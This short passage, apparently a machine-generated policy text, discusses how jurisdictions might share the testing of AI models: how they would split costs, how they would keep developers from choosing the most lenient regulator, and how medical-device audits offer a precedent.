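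If one jurisdiction tested models on behalf of several, the others would need to contribute to the cost. Otherwise, a developer that sells only in the testing jurisdiction would help pay for tests that the others rely on. Developers might also send their models to whichever regulator had the easiest tests, so the jurisdictions would have to agree on a common set of tests and keep the right to repeat any test whose result they doubted.

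Medical-device makers already have a similar arrangement, in which a single audit of their quality controls can satisfy regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Each country still decides which devices to allow.
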